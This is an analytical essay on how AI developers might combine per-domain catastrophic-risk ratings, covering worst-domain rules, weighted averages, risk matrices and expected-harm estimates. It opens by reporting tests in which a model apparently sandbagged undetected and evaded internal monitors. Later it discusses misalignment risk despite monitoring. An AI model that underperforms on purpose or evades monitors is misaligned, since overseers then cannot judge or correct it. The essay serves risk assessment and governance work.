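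Domains outside the tracked list can't affect the maximum. In 2025, OpenAI placed sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) and undermining safeguards in its "Research Categories", for which it did not yet have mature evaluations. When it released Astra, OpenAI reported that the model could sandbag undetected in adversarial tests and could sometimes evade internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring in these tests, and it found Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor. Even a much more worrying result in these areas would not change the highest tracked rating.

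The developer can partly fix this with a tie-break, comparing two profiles by their worst ratings, then by their second-worst if those are equal, and so on. Sorted from worst to best, the developer's profile is 4, 3, 2, 2. If biology rises to 4, the profile becomes 4, 4, 2, 2, which ranks as riskier. Social choice theorists call this kind of ordering lexicographic. It requires no more comparability than the original rule, and it would register every change described above in the developer's own ratings. However, it still ranks (4, 1, 1, 1) as riskier than (3, 3, 3, 3), because no number of 3s can outweigh a single 4.

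### Small risks that add up

Several small risks can accumulate into a significant one. Showing this requires probabilities rather than ratings from 1 to 5, because the highest rating among four domains rated 2 is still 2, and it would be the same with forty domains.

Suppose the developer calls a risk "low" if its chance is below 1% a year, and each of four domains has a chance of 0.9%. Every domain is low, so the overall rating is low. If the four events are independent, the chance that none of them happens in a year is 0.991 multiplied by itself four times, or 96.45%. The chance of at least one is therefore

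1 − 0.991⁴ ≈ 3.55%,

well above the developer's own limit. If the chances stay the same and the years are also independent, the chance of at least one event in five years is 1 − 0.991²⁰, or about 16.5%. A verdict of "low" for each domain, the form Anthropic has used, therefore doesn't establish that the total is low.

The events may not be independent. OpenAI warned in 2023 that its categories were "likely to interact with each other". But limits on the total hold whatever the dependence between the events:

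largest single chance ≤ chance of at least one ≤ sum of the chances

The total chance of at least one event is no lower than the chance of the most likely event, because whenever that event happens, at least one event has happened. The two chances are equal if the other events happen only in years when the most likely one does. The total is no higher than the sum of the individual chances, because the sum counts a year with two events twice. It equals the sum if no two events ever happen in the same year. For four chances of 0.9%, the total is between 0.9% and 3.6%.

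If the risks are independent, the combined probability is very close to the upper limit, because two rare events seldom happen in the same year. The worst-domain rule, applied to probabilities, gives the lower limit, which is correct only if the smaller risks never occur without the largest. That could be roughly true if a single failure, such as the theft of a model, caused all of them. It seems a strange assumption for most pairs of domains, since a criminal group that attacks a power grid doesn't usually release a pathogen in the same year.

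Accumulation matters less when one chance is much larger than the others. In a year without the autonomy event, the invented developer's other three chances are 5%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The chance of at least one event is between 5% and 5.101%, so the largest chance alone is a close approximation. However, this total counts a $20 billion loss and a billion deaths as one catastrophe each. The worst-domain rule therefore gives a good estimate here of how often something goes wrong, but leaves out how bad it would be.

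### Splitting and merging domains

When ratings are based on probability, the overall rating also depends on how the developer divides risks into domains. Suppose the biological domain has a 1.6% chance of catastrophe in a year, which is above the 1% limit. The developer then splits the domain between two teams, one for known pathogens and one for new ones, and each finds a 0.8% chance. Both domains are now rated low, and so is the overall risk, although the total chance of catastrophe has not fallen. Conversely, if the developer merged its four 0.9% domains into one called "catastrophic harm", that domain would have a chance of about 3.55% and would no longer be rated low.

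This can happen without bad motives. Teams specialize as they grow, and a more detailed assessment is usually better. OpenAI wrote that it chose its groupings for operational efficiency and to keep the list of categories compact. Those reasons are sensible, but they don't ensure that each category contains a similar share of the total risk.

Levels based on capability are less sensitive to splitting a category. A model reaches OpenAI's Tier 2 for CBRN if it can help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. If OpenAI split the category in two and kept the definitions, at least one of the new categories would be at Tier 2 whenever the old one was, so the highest tier would stay the same. Splitting the category can't hide any of the total chance of harm, because the tiers never measured it.

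For probabilities, the developer can fix the problem by setting a limit on the total and dividing it among the domains. With a total limit of 1% and four equal shares, each domain gets 0.25%. If every domain stays within its share, the chance of at least one event is at most 1%, however the events depend on each other. A developer who splits a domain in two must also split its share, which removes the advantage of splitting. This method can be too strict, since even with every domain at its limit, the true total would be only 0.25% if all four events always occurred together.

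Equal shares would also allow a billion-death event the same chance as a $20 billion loss. The developer would probably want to give cyber a larger share and misalignment a much smaller one. It would then have to settle how much weight each domain gets, which the worst-domain rule was supposed to avoid.

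## Weighting and averaging the domain scores

A weighted score has the weight of each domain written into its formula:

score = (b × biological) + (c × cyber) + (a × autonomy) + (m × misalignment)

The four weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the overall score is a weighted average of the domain scores. With equal weights of 0.25, the hypothetical developer's profile of (3, 4, 2, 2) scores 2.75.

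Suppose the developer compares this profile, A, with profile B, from a second release plan that shuts off almost all of the model's cyber abilities but drops most of the biological safeguards. With the domains in the same order, B is (5, 1, 2, 2), which scores 2.5. This score makes B look safer than A, although B's biological rating is critical.

### Weights as exchange rates

Moving from A to B raises the biology score by two steps and lowers the cyber score by three. With equal weights, one step in cyber offsets one step in biology, so B looks safer. In general, if b and c are the weights for biology and cyber, it takes b/c steps in cyber to offset one step in biology, so B looks safer whenever b/c is below 1.5. With weights of 0.4 for biology, 0.1 for cyber, 0.2 for autonomy and 0.3 for misalignment, b/c is 4. A then scores 2.6 and B scores 3.1, so A looks safer.

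In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is the rate at which one item substitutes for the other, and this rate depends on the units. Munda and Nardo (2005) prove this in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* and call it a mistake to choose weights by how important each item is, as people often do. A composite indicator is a single score built from several statistics, such as a country's sustainability rating. In the paper's example, €100 million of extra GDP makes up for a fall of one percentage point in protected species, so the ratio of the weights is 100 million. If the index uses GDP per person instead, the same trade-off might be €100 for one point, and the ratio is 100, even though nobody's view of the importance of wildlife has changed.

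In an average, the rate at which one domain's score offsets another's is also the same everywhere on the scale, so low ratings can offset even a critical one. Of the 625 possible profiles, 40 contain a critical rating but have a lower equal-weight average than the developer's 2.75. For example, (5, 1, 1, 1) averages 2, or "low".

Equal weights also set exchange rates between domains. The European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD published in 2008, notes that most composite indicators use equal weights, and that these can disguise a lack of evidence or agreement about the right weights. Equal weights also give more influence to topics with more entries. If the developer split biology into known and new pathogens, and both parts kept the old rating, A would average 2.8 and B 3, so the split alone would make B rank as the riskier plan.

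An average handles accumulation even worse than the worst-domain rule does. If the developer discovers a fifth risk and rates it 1, A's average falls from 2.75 to 2.4, although the total risk can't have gone down.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting is a way of choosing weights that accounts for the range of each scale. The developer's board imagines a model rated 5 in every domain and asks which domain's rating it would most like to lower to 1. Suppose it picks biology and gives that improvement, or swing, 100 points. It then scores the other swings relative to this one, giving 75 points to misalignment, 50 to autonomy and 25 to cyber. Dividing each score by the total of 250 gives weights of 0.4 for biology, 0.3 for misalignment, 0.2 for autonomy and 0.1 for cyber, the same weights that made B riskier.

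These weights are valid only for the ranges the board had in mind. If the developer redefines level 5 in cyber so that a less capable model can reach it, as OpenAI did with its top cyber tier, the swing from 5 to 1 becomes smaller and should get fewer than 25 points. If the board keeps the old weight, each cyber step counts for too much. Asking how important cyber is wouldn't reveal the error, because its importance hasn't changed.

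Munda and Nardo consider only the trade-off method fully consistent. The board takes two plans that differ in just two domains and adjusts one rating until it judges the plans equally risky. If a one-step rise in biology exactly cancels a four-step fall in cyber, then biology's weight is four times cyber's (b = 4c). Three such judgments, plus the requirement that the weights sum to 1, determine all four weights. However, the method requires equal steps within each domain and certain ratings, and the developer has neither. Munda and Nardo concede that builders of composite indicators rarely meet these conditions.

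### Renumbering the levels

If the developer switches to the equally valid numbering 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the equal-weight averages become:

A: (4 + 8 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 4

B: (16 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 5.25

Under the old numbering, B was the safer plan because its 2-point rise in biology risk was smaller than its 3-point fall in cyber risk. Under the new numbering, the rise is 12 points and the fall is 7, so B is the riskier plan.

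Renumbering can also undo a careful choice of weights. If the developer uses the board's swing weights but numbers the levels 1, 5, 8, 9, 10, both plans score 6.6. The board would have to decide how large the steps between levels are in each domain, as well as how the domains compare.

### Geometric means

A geometric mean is a common way to limit compensation, where high scores in some domains offset a low score in another. For four domains, it is the fourth root of the product of the scores. The European Commission's handbook suggests it for index builders who want less compensation. A country with a very low score in one area then needs a much larger gain elsewhere to make up for it than it would under an ordinary average.

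A geometric mean penalizes imbalance in those indexes because a low score there is bad. The developer's ratings measure danger, so a low score is good and the geometric mean rewards imbalance. A gets 2.63 and B gets 2.11, which makes B look safer by a wider margin than the ordinary average did.

The developer would first have to turn its ratings into safety scores, for example by subtracting each from 6. A's scores become (3, 2, 4, 4), with a geometric mean of 3.13, and B's become (1, 5, 4, 4), with a geometric mean of 2.99, so A now ranks as safer. B still ranks as safer by the ordinary average of the same scores, 3.5 to 3.25.

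But the number 6 is arbitrary. Subtracting the ratings from 8 instead keeps every gap between them the same, yet B again scores as safer, by 5.24 to 5.18. A geometric mean needs a true zero, and the developer has no obvious way to decide what zero safety would be.

Alternatively, the developer could keep the danger ratings, average their squares and take the square root. This gives 2.87 for A and 2.92 for B. As the power increases, the largest rating counts for more, and the result approaches that of the worst-domain rule. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) point out that such "power means" have the same drawbacks as an ordinary average of transformed scores, including compensation. Squaring amounts to renumbering the levels 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and then averaging as before.

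### Weighted scores in practice

The handbook shows the effect of weights by applying five weighting methods to the same index of technological achievement, which covers 23 countries and eight indicators. Finland comes first under all five, but South Korea is fifth with equal weights and second when experts set the weights by comparing indicators in pairs. Norway is sixteenth under the experts' weights and fifth under "benefit of the doubt", which gives each country the weights that suit it best. A developer that chose its weights after seeing its ratings could give itself the same advantage.

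In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) grade the written safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. They weight the criteria by their own judgment and then give equal weight to four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. A high score means that a company's commitments are good and does not measure how dangerous its models are.

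Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33%, though Anthropic's score is based on a May 2025 policy that it has since replaced. The lead depends on the weight given to governance, where Anthropic scores 49% and OpenAI 35%. If governance counted for 15% of the total and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would lead by about 33.0% to 32.3%. Averaging also lets higher scores in some dimensions make up for a low score in another. xAI and NVIDIA both score 16% overall, although xAI scores only 5% for its safeguards and NVIDIA scores 14%.

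The Dutch government has used weighting to compare threats as different as floods and cyber attacks. *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities* (Van der Horst, Pruyt, Wijnmalen and colleagues, 2012) describes how experts grade the impact of each scenario at one of five levels on ten criteria, such as deaths, costs and damage to nature. Analysts convert the grades to powers of 3, so that each level counts three times as much as the one below, and combine them with equal weights. If the developer numbered its own levels this way (1, 3, 9, 27, 81), A would average 10.5 and B 22.

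The Dutch analysts then check how much the result depends on these choices. They repeat the calculation with equal gaps between the letters, which emphasizes scenarios that score fairly high on many criteria, and with powers of 10, which emphasizes catastrophic scores. They also give equal weight to the five national interests behind the criteria. Physical security has three of the ten criteria and the economy has one, so this lowers physical security's weight from 30% to 20% and raises the economy's from 10% to 20%.

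Four further sets of weights were meant to represent the different values of Dutch society. Pruyt and Wijnmalen (2010) describe a "pluralistic weighting approach" in the original method, which the government approved in 2007. But Van der Horst and colleagues report that later research could not confirm that the sets matched Dutch people's values. They still kept using the sets to spot scenarios whose position depends on the weights.

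ANV, a network of Dutch research institutes and intelligence services, assesses more than 60 scenarios against an expanded list of 18 criteria in its *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2022). The limits for deaths and costs both rise tenfold from one class to the next, and "serious" means 100 to 1,000 deaths or €500 million to €5 billion. If the two criteria have equal weight, these classes imply an exchange rate of €5 million per death at every class limit.

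The Dutch method has a narrower purpose than the developer's score. It combines several kinds of impact from one event, and ANV reports likelihood separately rather than multiplying it by impact. Van der Horst and colleagues explain that a single number would distract from impact and likelihood as separate dimensions. ANV also does not average floods with pandemics to get a total risk for the country. The method is therefore a good precedent for comparing different kinds of harm, but a weak one for reaching an overall judgment.

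### Risk matrices

A developer's domain ratings may already combine chance and severity before it applies any weights. Many organizations combine the two with a risk matrix, a grid with chance on one side, severity on the other and a priority level in each cell. The EU's Code of Practice allows word pairs for probability and impact that would fit into such a grid.

Cox (2008) analysed the mathematics of risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Very different risks often land in the same cell, and a matrix can give a smaller risk the higher rating. A walk-through of Cox's proof on the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that ranking errors can occur even when likelihood and severity are unrelated. If the more likely risks tend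 to be less severe, a random ranking can be better than the matrix.

A two-by-two matrix can give a higher rating to the risk with the lower expected harm. Suppose harm runs from 0 to 100, and a risk is rated medium if only its harm is above 50 or only its chance is above 50%, and low if neither is. A 45% chance of a harm of 30 is then rated low, and a 65% chance of a harm of 10 is rated medium. But the expected harm is 13.5 for the first and only 6.5 for the second. If chance in percent and harm always add up to 75, as they do here, the matrix gets the order wrong for every pair of risks it rates differently.

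The developer's risks have a similar pattern, since misalignment has the largest death toll and the smallest chance. Leaving aside the autonomy event, the Dutch classes would make misalignment "catastrophic" and "very unlikely", and biology "catastrophic" and "unlikely". Any sensible matrix would then rate biology at least as high as misalignment, even though the expected deaths per year are 10,000 for misalignment and 1,000 for biology. This happens because the top class includes everything above 10,000 deaths, so a million deaths and a billion deaths are classed the same.

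Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu examined Cox's warning using data on infections from tainted blood. They accept that a matrix can still help people discuss risks and separate high ones from low ones. Averaging scores from a matrix is a more demanding use, because any error in the matrix would carry into the overall score.

### How much varying the weights helps

Weighted scores have the advantage that anyone can see the weights. A board member who has the ratings can recalculate the score and try other weights, as with the comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI above. The worst-domain rule depends on similar judgments, but they are hidden in the definitions of the levels. The OECD warns that people often misread composite indexes because it isn't clear how they were calculated. The developer would need to publish the definitions of the levels as well as the weights, since nobody can interpret a weight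 without knowing what levels 1 and 5 mean.

The developer can also ask several people for weights. In budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the items and the organizer averages the results. The European Commission's handbook advises against choosing specialists in single indicators. For example, it recommends that biodiversity experts, rather than ornithologists, weight a biodiversity index. For trade-offs between the economy, society and the environment, it says the right "experts" are ordinary voters. By this reasoning, the developer's biologists and cyber specialists shouldn't set the weights between their own domains. The handbook also warns that experts may give more points to whatever they think governments have neglected, in which case the weights would measure urgency instead of importance.

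Averaging a panel's weights can hide a disagreement. If half the panel chooses equal weights and the other half chooses the board's swing weights, the averaged weights give 2.675 for A and 2.8 for B. The published result would rank B as riskier, although half the panel chose weights that rank it as safer.

Varying the weights to see whether the verdict changes is more informative. The table shows the results for A and B under five numberings of the levels. The last column gives the share of all possible sets of weights under which B is judged safer, counting every set as equally likely.

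| Numbers for the five levels | A, equal weights | B, equal weights | Weights that make B safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.75 | 5.25 | 80% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 | 5.25 | 37% |
| 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | 10.5 | 22 | 27% |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 280 | 2,505 | 9% |

The Dutch analysts were right to vary both the weights and the numbers assigned to the score levels, because the numbers matter just as much. But if a developer allows every set of weights and every numbering, the only comparisons that always hold are those where one profile is at least as good as the other in every domain and better in at least one. Most profiles then can't be ranked against the developer's own.

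To get further, the developer has to rule out some weights by argument, but it doesn't need exact values. With levels numbered 1 to 5, the board can settle the comparison between A and B by agreeing that a step in biology counts at least as much as two steps in cyber. That claim is much easier to defend than an exact weight such as 0.4.

Varying the weights doesn't answer the objection to compensation, because people may object to trading one domain's risk against another's at any rate. Changing the numbers assigned to the score levels can partly answer it. If those numbers are powers of 10 and the domains have equal weights, four 4s add up to 4,000, which is less than the 10,000 for a single 5. The average then ranks profiles exactly as the worst-domain rule with its tie-break does, so the developer gains nothing by averaging.

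Munda and Nardo recommend a form of voting for people who want weights to express importance. Each domain's weight would count as votes for the plan rated safer in that domain. A is rated safer in biology, B is rated safer in cyber, and the plans tie in the other two domains, so A would win by 0.4 to 0.1 with the board's weights. Renumbering the ratings in the same order could not change this result, because the vote uses only their order. However, the vote also ignores the size of the differences, so a rise in biology from 1 to 2 would count as much as a rise from 1 to 5.

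A simpler solution is to set a limit for each domain and average the scores only for profiles that stay within every limit. If the biological limit were 4, the developer would reject B before calculating its average.

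## Converting every domain to expected harm

The worst-domain rule and the weighted score both start from the ratings in the developer's table. Expected harm starts from the other two columns, the chance of each event and the harm it would do. To calculate it, the developer:

1. lists the scenarios that could end in catastrophe (here, one per domain)
2. estimates the chance and the harm for each scenario and multiplies them
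3. chooses an exchange rate that puts every harm in the same unit
4. adds up the results.

At $10 million per death, the sum looks like this:

| Domain | Chance × harm | Expected harm a year, in deaths | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.1% × 1 million deaths | 1,000 | 9% |
| Cyber | 5% × $20 billion = $1 billion | 100 | 1% |
| Misalignment | 0.001% × 1 billion deaths | 10,000 | 90% |
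| Total | | 11,100 | |

Autonomy has no row because it does no direct harm, and the chances are those for a year without the autonomy event.

Cyber alone set the worst-domain rating, but it makes up less than 1% of this total. Misalignment, which the developer's experts rated only 2, makes up 90% and has the least evidence of any domain. If the developer lowered its probability estimate for misalignment a hundredfold, to 1 in 10 million, there would be no record of incidents to prove the new figure wrong. Expected deaths from misalignment would fall to 100 and the total to 1,200, of which biology would make up 83%.

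Expected harm avoids several problems with the earlier rules. Small risks add up. Splitting biology between two teams changes nothing, because the two parts still sum to 1,000 expected deaths a year. The addition is correct whether or not the events are independent, provided each chance is right. Management can also compare safety projects directly. Cutting the chance of the biological event by a fifth prevents 200 expected deaths a year, and cutting the chance of the misalignment event by a twentieth prevents 500.

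The developer can also compare the total, $111 billion a year, with the benefits of its work, if it can put a dollar value on them. If the benefits were worth $50 billion a year, the risks would outweigh them. With the lower chance of misalignment, the risks would come to $12 billion, which is less than the benefits.

To call the total "low", the developer still needs a limit in the same unit, preferably one it set before doing the calculation. The same total can sound disastrous when expressed as 11,100 deaths a year, or negligible when expressed as about a 1.4-in-a-million chance of dying each year for each of the world's 8 billion people.

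### Putting a price on a death

Economists usually price deaths with the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million, although none of them has agreed to die for that amount. US agencies use figures of roughly this size when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

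Applying this price to catastrophes extends it far beyond the cases it was estimated from. A billion deaths at $10 million each come to $10 quadrillion, about 80 times what the world economy produces in a year. Nobody could pay that, so the figure is useful only for comparing risks. The method also produces higher values in richer countries, where people can spend more on safety. The developer uses one rate for everyone, which is an ethical choice that can't be derived from people's spending.

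Other documents imply different rates. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets thresholds in both casualties and dollars. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The damage has to come from a single incident. If 50 deaths and $1 billion are equally bad, one death is worth $20 million, though this is an inference and not a figure in the law. The same reasoning would also value a serious injury at $20 million, which suggests that the legislators wanted two convenient triggers and had no exchange rate in mind.

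OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which implies roughly $100 million per death if read the same way. Anthropic avoids equating deaths with dollars in its February report. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for the most severe harms such as existential threats, and addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents.

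For the invented developer, the choice among these rates hardly matters:

| Source of the rate | Dollars per death | Cyber, in equivalent deaths a year | Misalignment's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's conversion | About $8 million | 120 | 90% |
| The developer's choice | $10 million | 100 | 90% |
| SB 53, by inference | $20 million | 50 | 90% |
| OpenAI's severe harm, by inference | About $100 million | 10 | 91% |

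Cyber would overtake biology only if the developer priced a death below $1 million. This result depends on the size of the cyber loss. If an attack caused $2 trillion in losses instead of $20 billion, the expected harm from cyber would equal that from misalignment at $10 million per death, but would be only a tenth of it at $100 million. The developer should therefore check whether the exchange rate matters before debating it for months.

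### Models of biological harm

Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, shows how someone might arrive at a figure like the developer's 0.1% for biology. The model covers a single scenario, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. It has six parameters:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
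- the share whom the authorities would still catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of people the epidemic would kill.

Righetti drew on case studies of bioterrorism, interviews, a forecasting survey and comparisons with other kinds of events. The scenario with AI help assumes that models help attackers plan and enable another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make viruses as complex as influenza. This raises the estimated number of people able to engineer a virus from 89,000 to 981,000. Six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting, then reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates.

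| Estimate, with 90% range | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic in a year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The reviewers' figures are reassuringly close to Righetti's, although the reviewers worked from the same model and may have anchored on its numbers. The ranges better reflect how uncertain the estimates are. The top of Righetti's range for the scenario with AI help is about 250 times the bottom.

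The lopsided range also makes the central figure of 14,000 deaths a year awkward to use. Righetti plots the 50th percentile of the simulated results, but expected harm requires the average, which is higher because a few very bad cases pull it up. Even multiplying the central chance by the central death toll of 2.5 million gives about 26,000 deaths a year. A developer that put 14,000 into its total would understate the risk, perhaps several times over.

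The developer would also need to adjust Righetti's figures for AI help. They assume no additional safeguards, so they aren't residual risk, and they leave out states and other pathogens such as anthrax, so they cover only part of the biological domain. To count only the harm its models add, the developer has to subtract the baseline, which leaves Righetti's 12,000.

### Models of cyber harm

Cyber has more data, and researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, tried their general method there first. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start with representative scenarios, break each into measurable steps, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose indicators of AI capability, ask experts how each level of capability would change the estimates, and combine the answers by simulation. The unit of harm depends on the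 domain, and for cyber it is dollars.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker in a year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so modest help at each step can greatly increase the overall chance of success. For example, an attack with five steps, each 80% likely to succeed, has a 33% chance of success. If AI raises each step to 90%, the overall chance rises to 59%.

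The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The experts estimated how the risk would change if AI could solve progressively harder tasks from two sets of hacking tests. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They estimated again after a discussion led by superforecasters. Because one scenario took 50 estimates per expert in each round, the researchers used five experts simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with a different professional background, for the other scenarios.

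On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these estimates together, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, it lowered them. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their giving narrower ranges than the baseline. A narrower range excludes the most expensive cases and lowers the average, so some of the apparent decrease came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues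 advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. That seems right, since eight of the nine results depend on simulated experts, whom the researchers could check against a human panel in only one scenario.

Anterola and colleagues went a step further in 2026 and proposed expected harm as a common basis for companies' misuse thresholds. Their formula for the harm that AI adds is

added harm = (attempts × chance of success × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

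summed over every type of attack. A multiplier then adjusts the result for how the company releases the model. Public access through an online interface counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and publishing the model for anyone to download can count as more.

For the cyber baseline, the researchers use an estimate of $500 billion a year in global damage, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which the researchers treat as a lower bound. The success rates, attack volumes and release multipliers are less firm, and the researchers describe them as their own illustrative assumptions.

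The invented developer's table also leaves out ordinary cybercrime, because its only cyber entry is one catastrophic attack. If the developer's models raised ordinary cybercrime just 1% above the baseline, the added damage would be about $5 billion a year, five times the expected loss from the catastrophic attack. Expected harm counts a dollar lost to phishing the same as a dollar lost to a failed power grid, so the assessor has to decide separately whether a verdict on catastrophic risk should include this damage.

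Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biology too limited to support a threshold. They didn't model harm from automated AI research, because it could worsen many other risks without following any particular path to harm, and they proposed tracking the rate of AI progress instead. Their approach therefore doesn't produce a total across domains.

### Anthropic's use of expected harm

Anthropic uses expected harm mainly to decide which threats deserve attention. According to a footnote in its February 2026 report, it "sometimes" roughly estimates expected harm and otherwise reasons informally about which threats would score highly.

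Another footnote contains a comparison that needs no exchange rate. If sabotage by AI models made the other catastrophes 50% more likely, its expected harm would be about half of theirs. Anthropic can say this without knowing how likely those catastrophes are or how many people they would kill, because the same unknowns appear on both sides of the comparison. This method won't work for comparing a pandemic with a cyber attack.

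Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with the model Claude Mythos Preview, splits misalignment risk into two parts, the risk that the model attempts something harmful and the risk that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. The size of the harm isn't a separate factor. In August, Anthropic added it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the new decomposition, which is a product of three terms:

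risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm given occurrence × fraction of harm unmitigated

Anthropic applied this to three kinds of misalignment. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. The main claims contain words for most of the terms and numbers for none:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Mitigation |
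|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate claim | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Covered by the same claim | Likely |

This makes the argument look more like a calculation than it is, because two readers could accept every word in the table and still get very different results. Suppose one takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" mitigation to leave 40% of the harm, while the other takes them to mean 0.01% and 20%. If the harm were a billion deaths, the first reader would calculate 4 million expected deaths and the second 20,000.

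Without numbers, it is also hard to tell why a rating changed. Axios reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. With numbers, a reader could see whether the incidents had changed the probability, the harm or the unmitigated fraction.

thezvi accepts the decomposition as true by definition but doubts that anyone can use it, since nobody knows how to measure the terms. That is too harsh. The three terms at least show where Anthropic has made no separate claim, as with the harm from pervasive misalignment, and critics can dispute one term at a time. For automated research Anthropic didn't get even that far, and wrote that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood.

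### Precision beyond the evidence

Most of the 11,100 total comes from a guess about misalignment, so the figure is less precise than it looks. Analysts of terrorism have argued about this kind of false precision for decades. Righetti cites two studies of nuclear terrorism, by Bunn in 2006 and Mueller in 2009, that reached very different conclusions with similar models. Many writers in the field recommend a "semi-quantitative" approach that puts qualitative judgments alongside the numbers.

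The US Department of Homeland Security faced a similar problem when it tried to compare terrorism with natural hazards. In 2010 the US National Research Council reviewed the department's methods. It considered the analysis of natural hazards good, since that analysis draws on long records, but not the analysis of terrorism. It advised against combining the two in a single measure and recommended qualitative comparisons instead. The developer's problem is harder because there are no past cases of catastrophic misalignment to draw on, as there are for terrorism.

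Murray and colleagues defend numerical estimates because people can check them. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in cyber damage and losses stay flat, something in the model was wrong. A prediction of "significant" damage is much harder to refute. Numbers also help experts see where they disagree. Being able to check estimates is a good reason to quantify cyber risk, where losses occur every year, but a much weaker one for misalignment, because decades without a catastrophe would be compatible with almost any small probability.

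The developer could publish ranges instead of single numbers. If every probability in its table could be ten times too high or too low, and all the errors went in the same direction, the total would be between 1,110 and 111,000 expected deaths. This range reflects the uncertainty better than the single figure of 11,100, but it might not help a board much in deciding whether to release a model.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

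In the developer's table, misalignment outweighs biology whenever its chance is above 1 in a million a year. A supporter of expected harm would call this correct, because a billion deaths are a thousand times worse than a million. But the developer can't tell a chance of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million, and its total expected harm depends on which is right.

Engineers do work with chances this small. US aviation rules, as Murray and colleagues describe them, limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. That is close to the developer's figure for misalignment. But if 10,000 aircraft were in the air at all times, a fleet exactly at the limit would have a catastrophic failure about every 11 years, so a badly wrong estimate would eventually show up in the accident record. The developer has no comparable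 record to check its estimate against, because it can observe only one civilisation.

Averaging the experts' opinions doesn't help much. Suppose half the misalignment team puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 and the other half at 1 in 10 million. The average is about 1 in 198,000, which gives 5,050 expected deaths and leaves misalignment with 82% of the total. The higher estimate almost completely determines the result. That is correct if both halves are equally credible, but it also means that one alarming estimate from a poorly informed expert can outweigh many careful ones.

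The developer might instead ignore any scenario with a chance below some floor, such as 1 in 500,000. The result would then depend on how it divided the risk into scenarios. Anthropic lists eight pathways to harm from misalignment. If the developer did the same and split its 1 in 100,000 chance evenly among them, each would have a chance of 1 in 800,000. All eight would fall below the floor, and the total would omit 10,000 expected deaths.

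A better option is to calculate the total with and without misalignment, which gives 11,100 and 1,100 expected deaths. If both totals lead to the same decision, the developer can make it without settling the argument about misalignment. Otherwise, the board has to decide how much to trust the misalignment estimate.

### Harms that resist a price

Some feared harms, such as people losing control of AI systems, are neither deaths nor lost money. Murray and colleagues hope to extend their method to loss of control, but they don't claim it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

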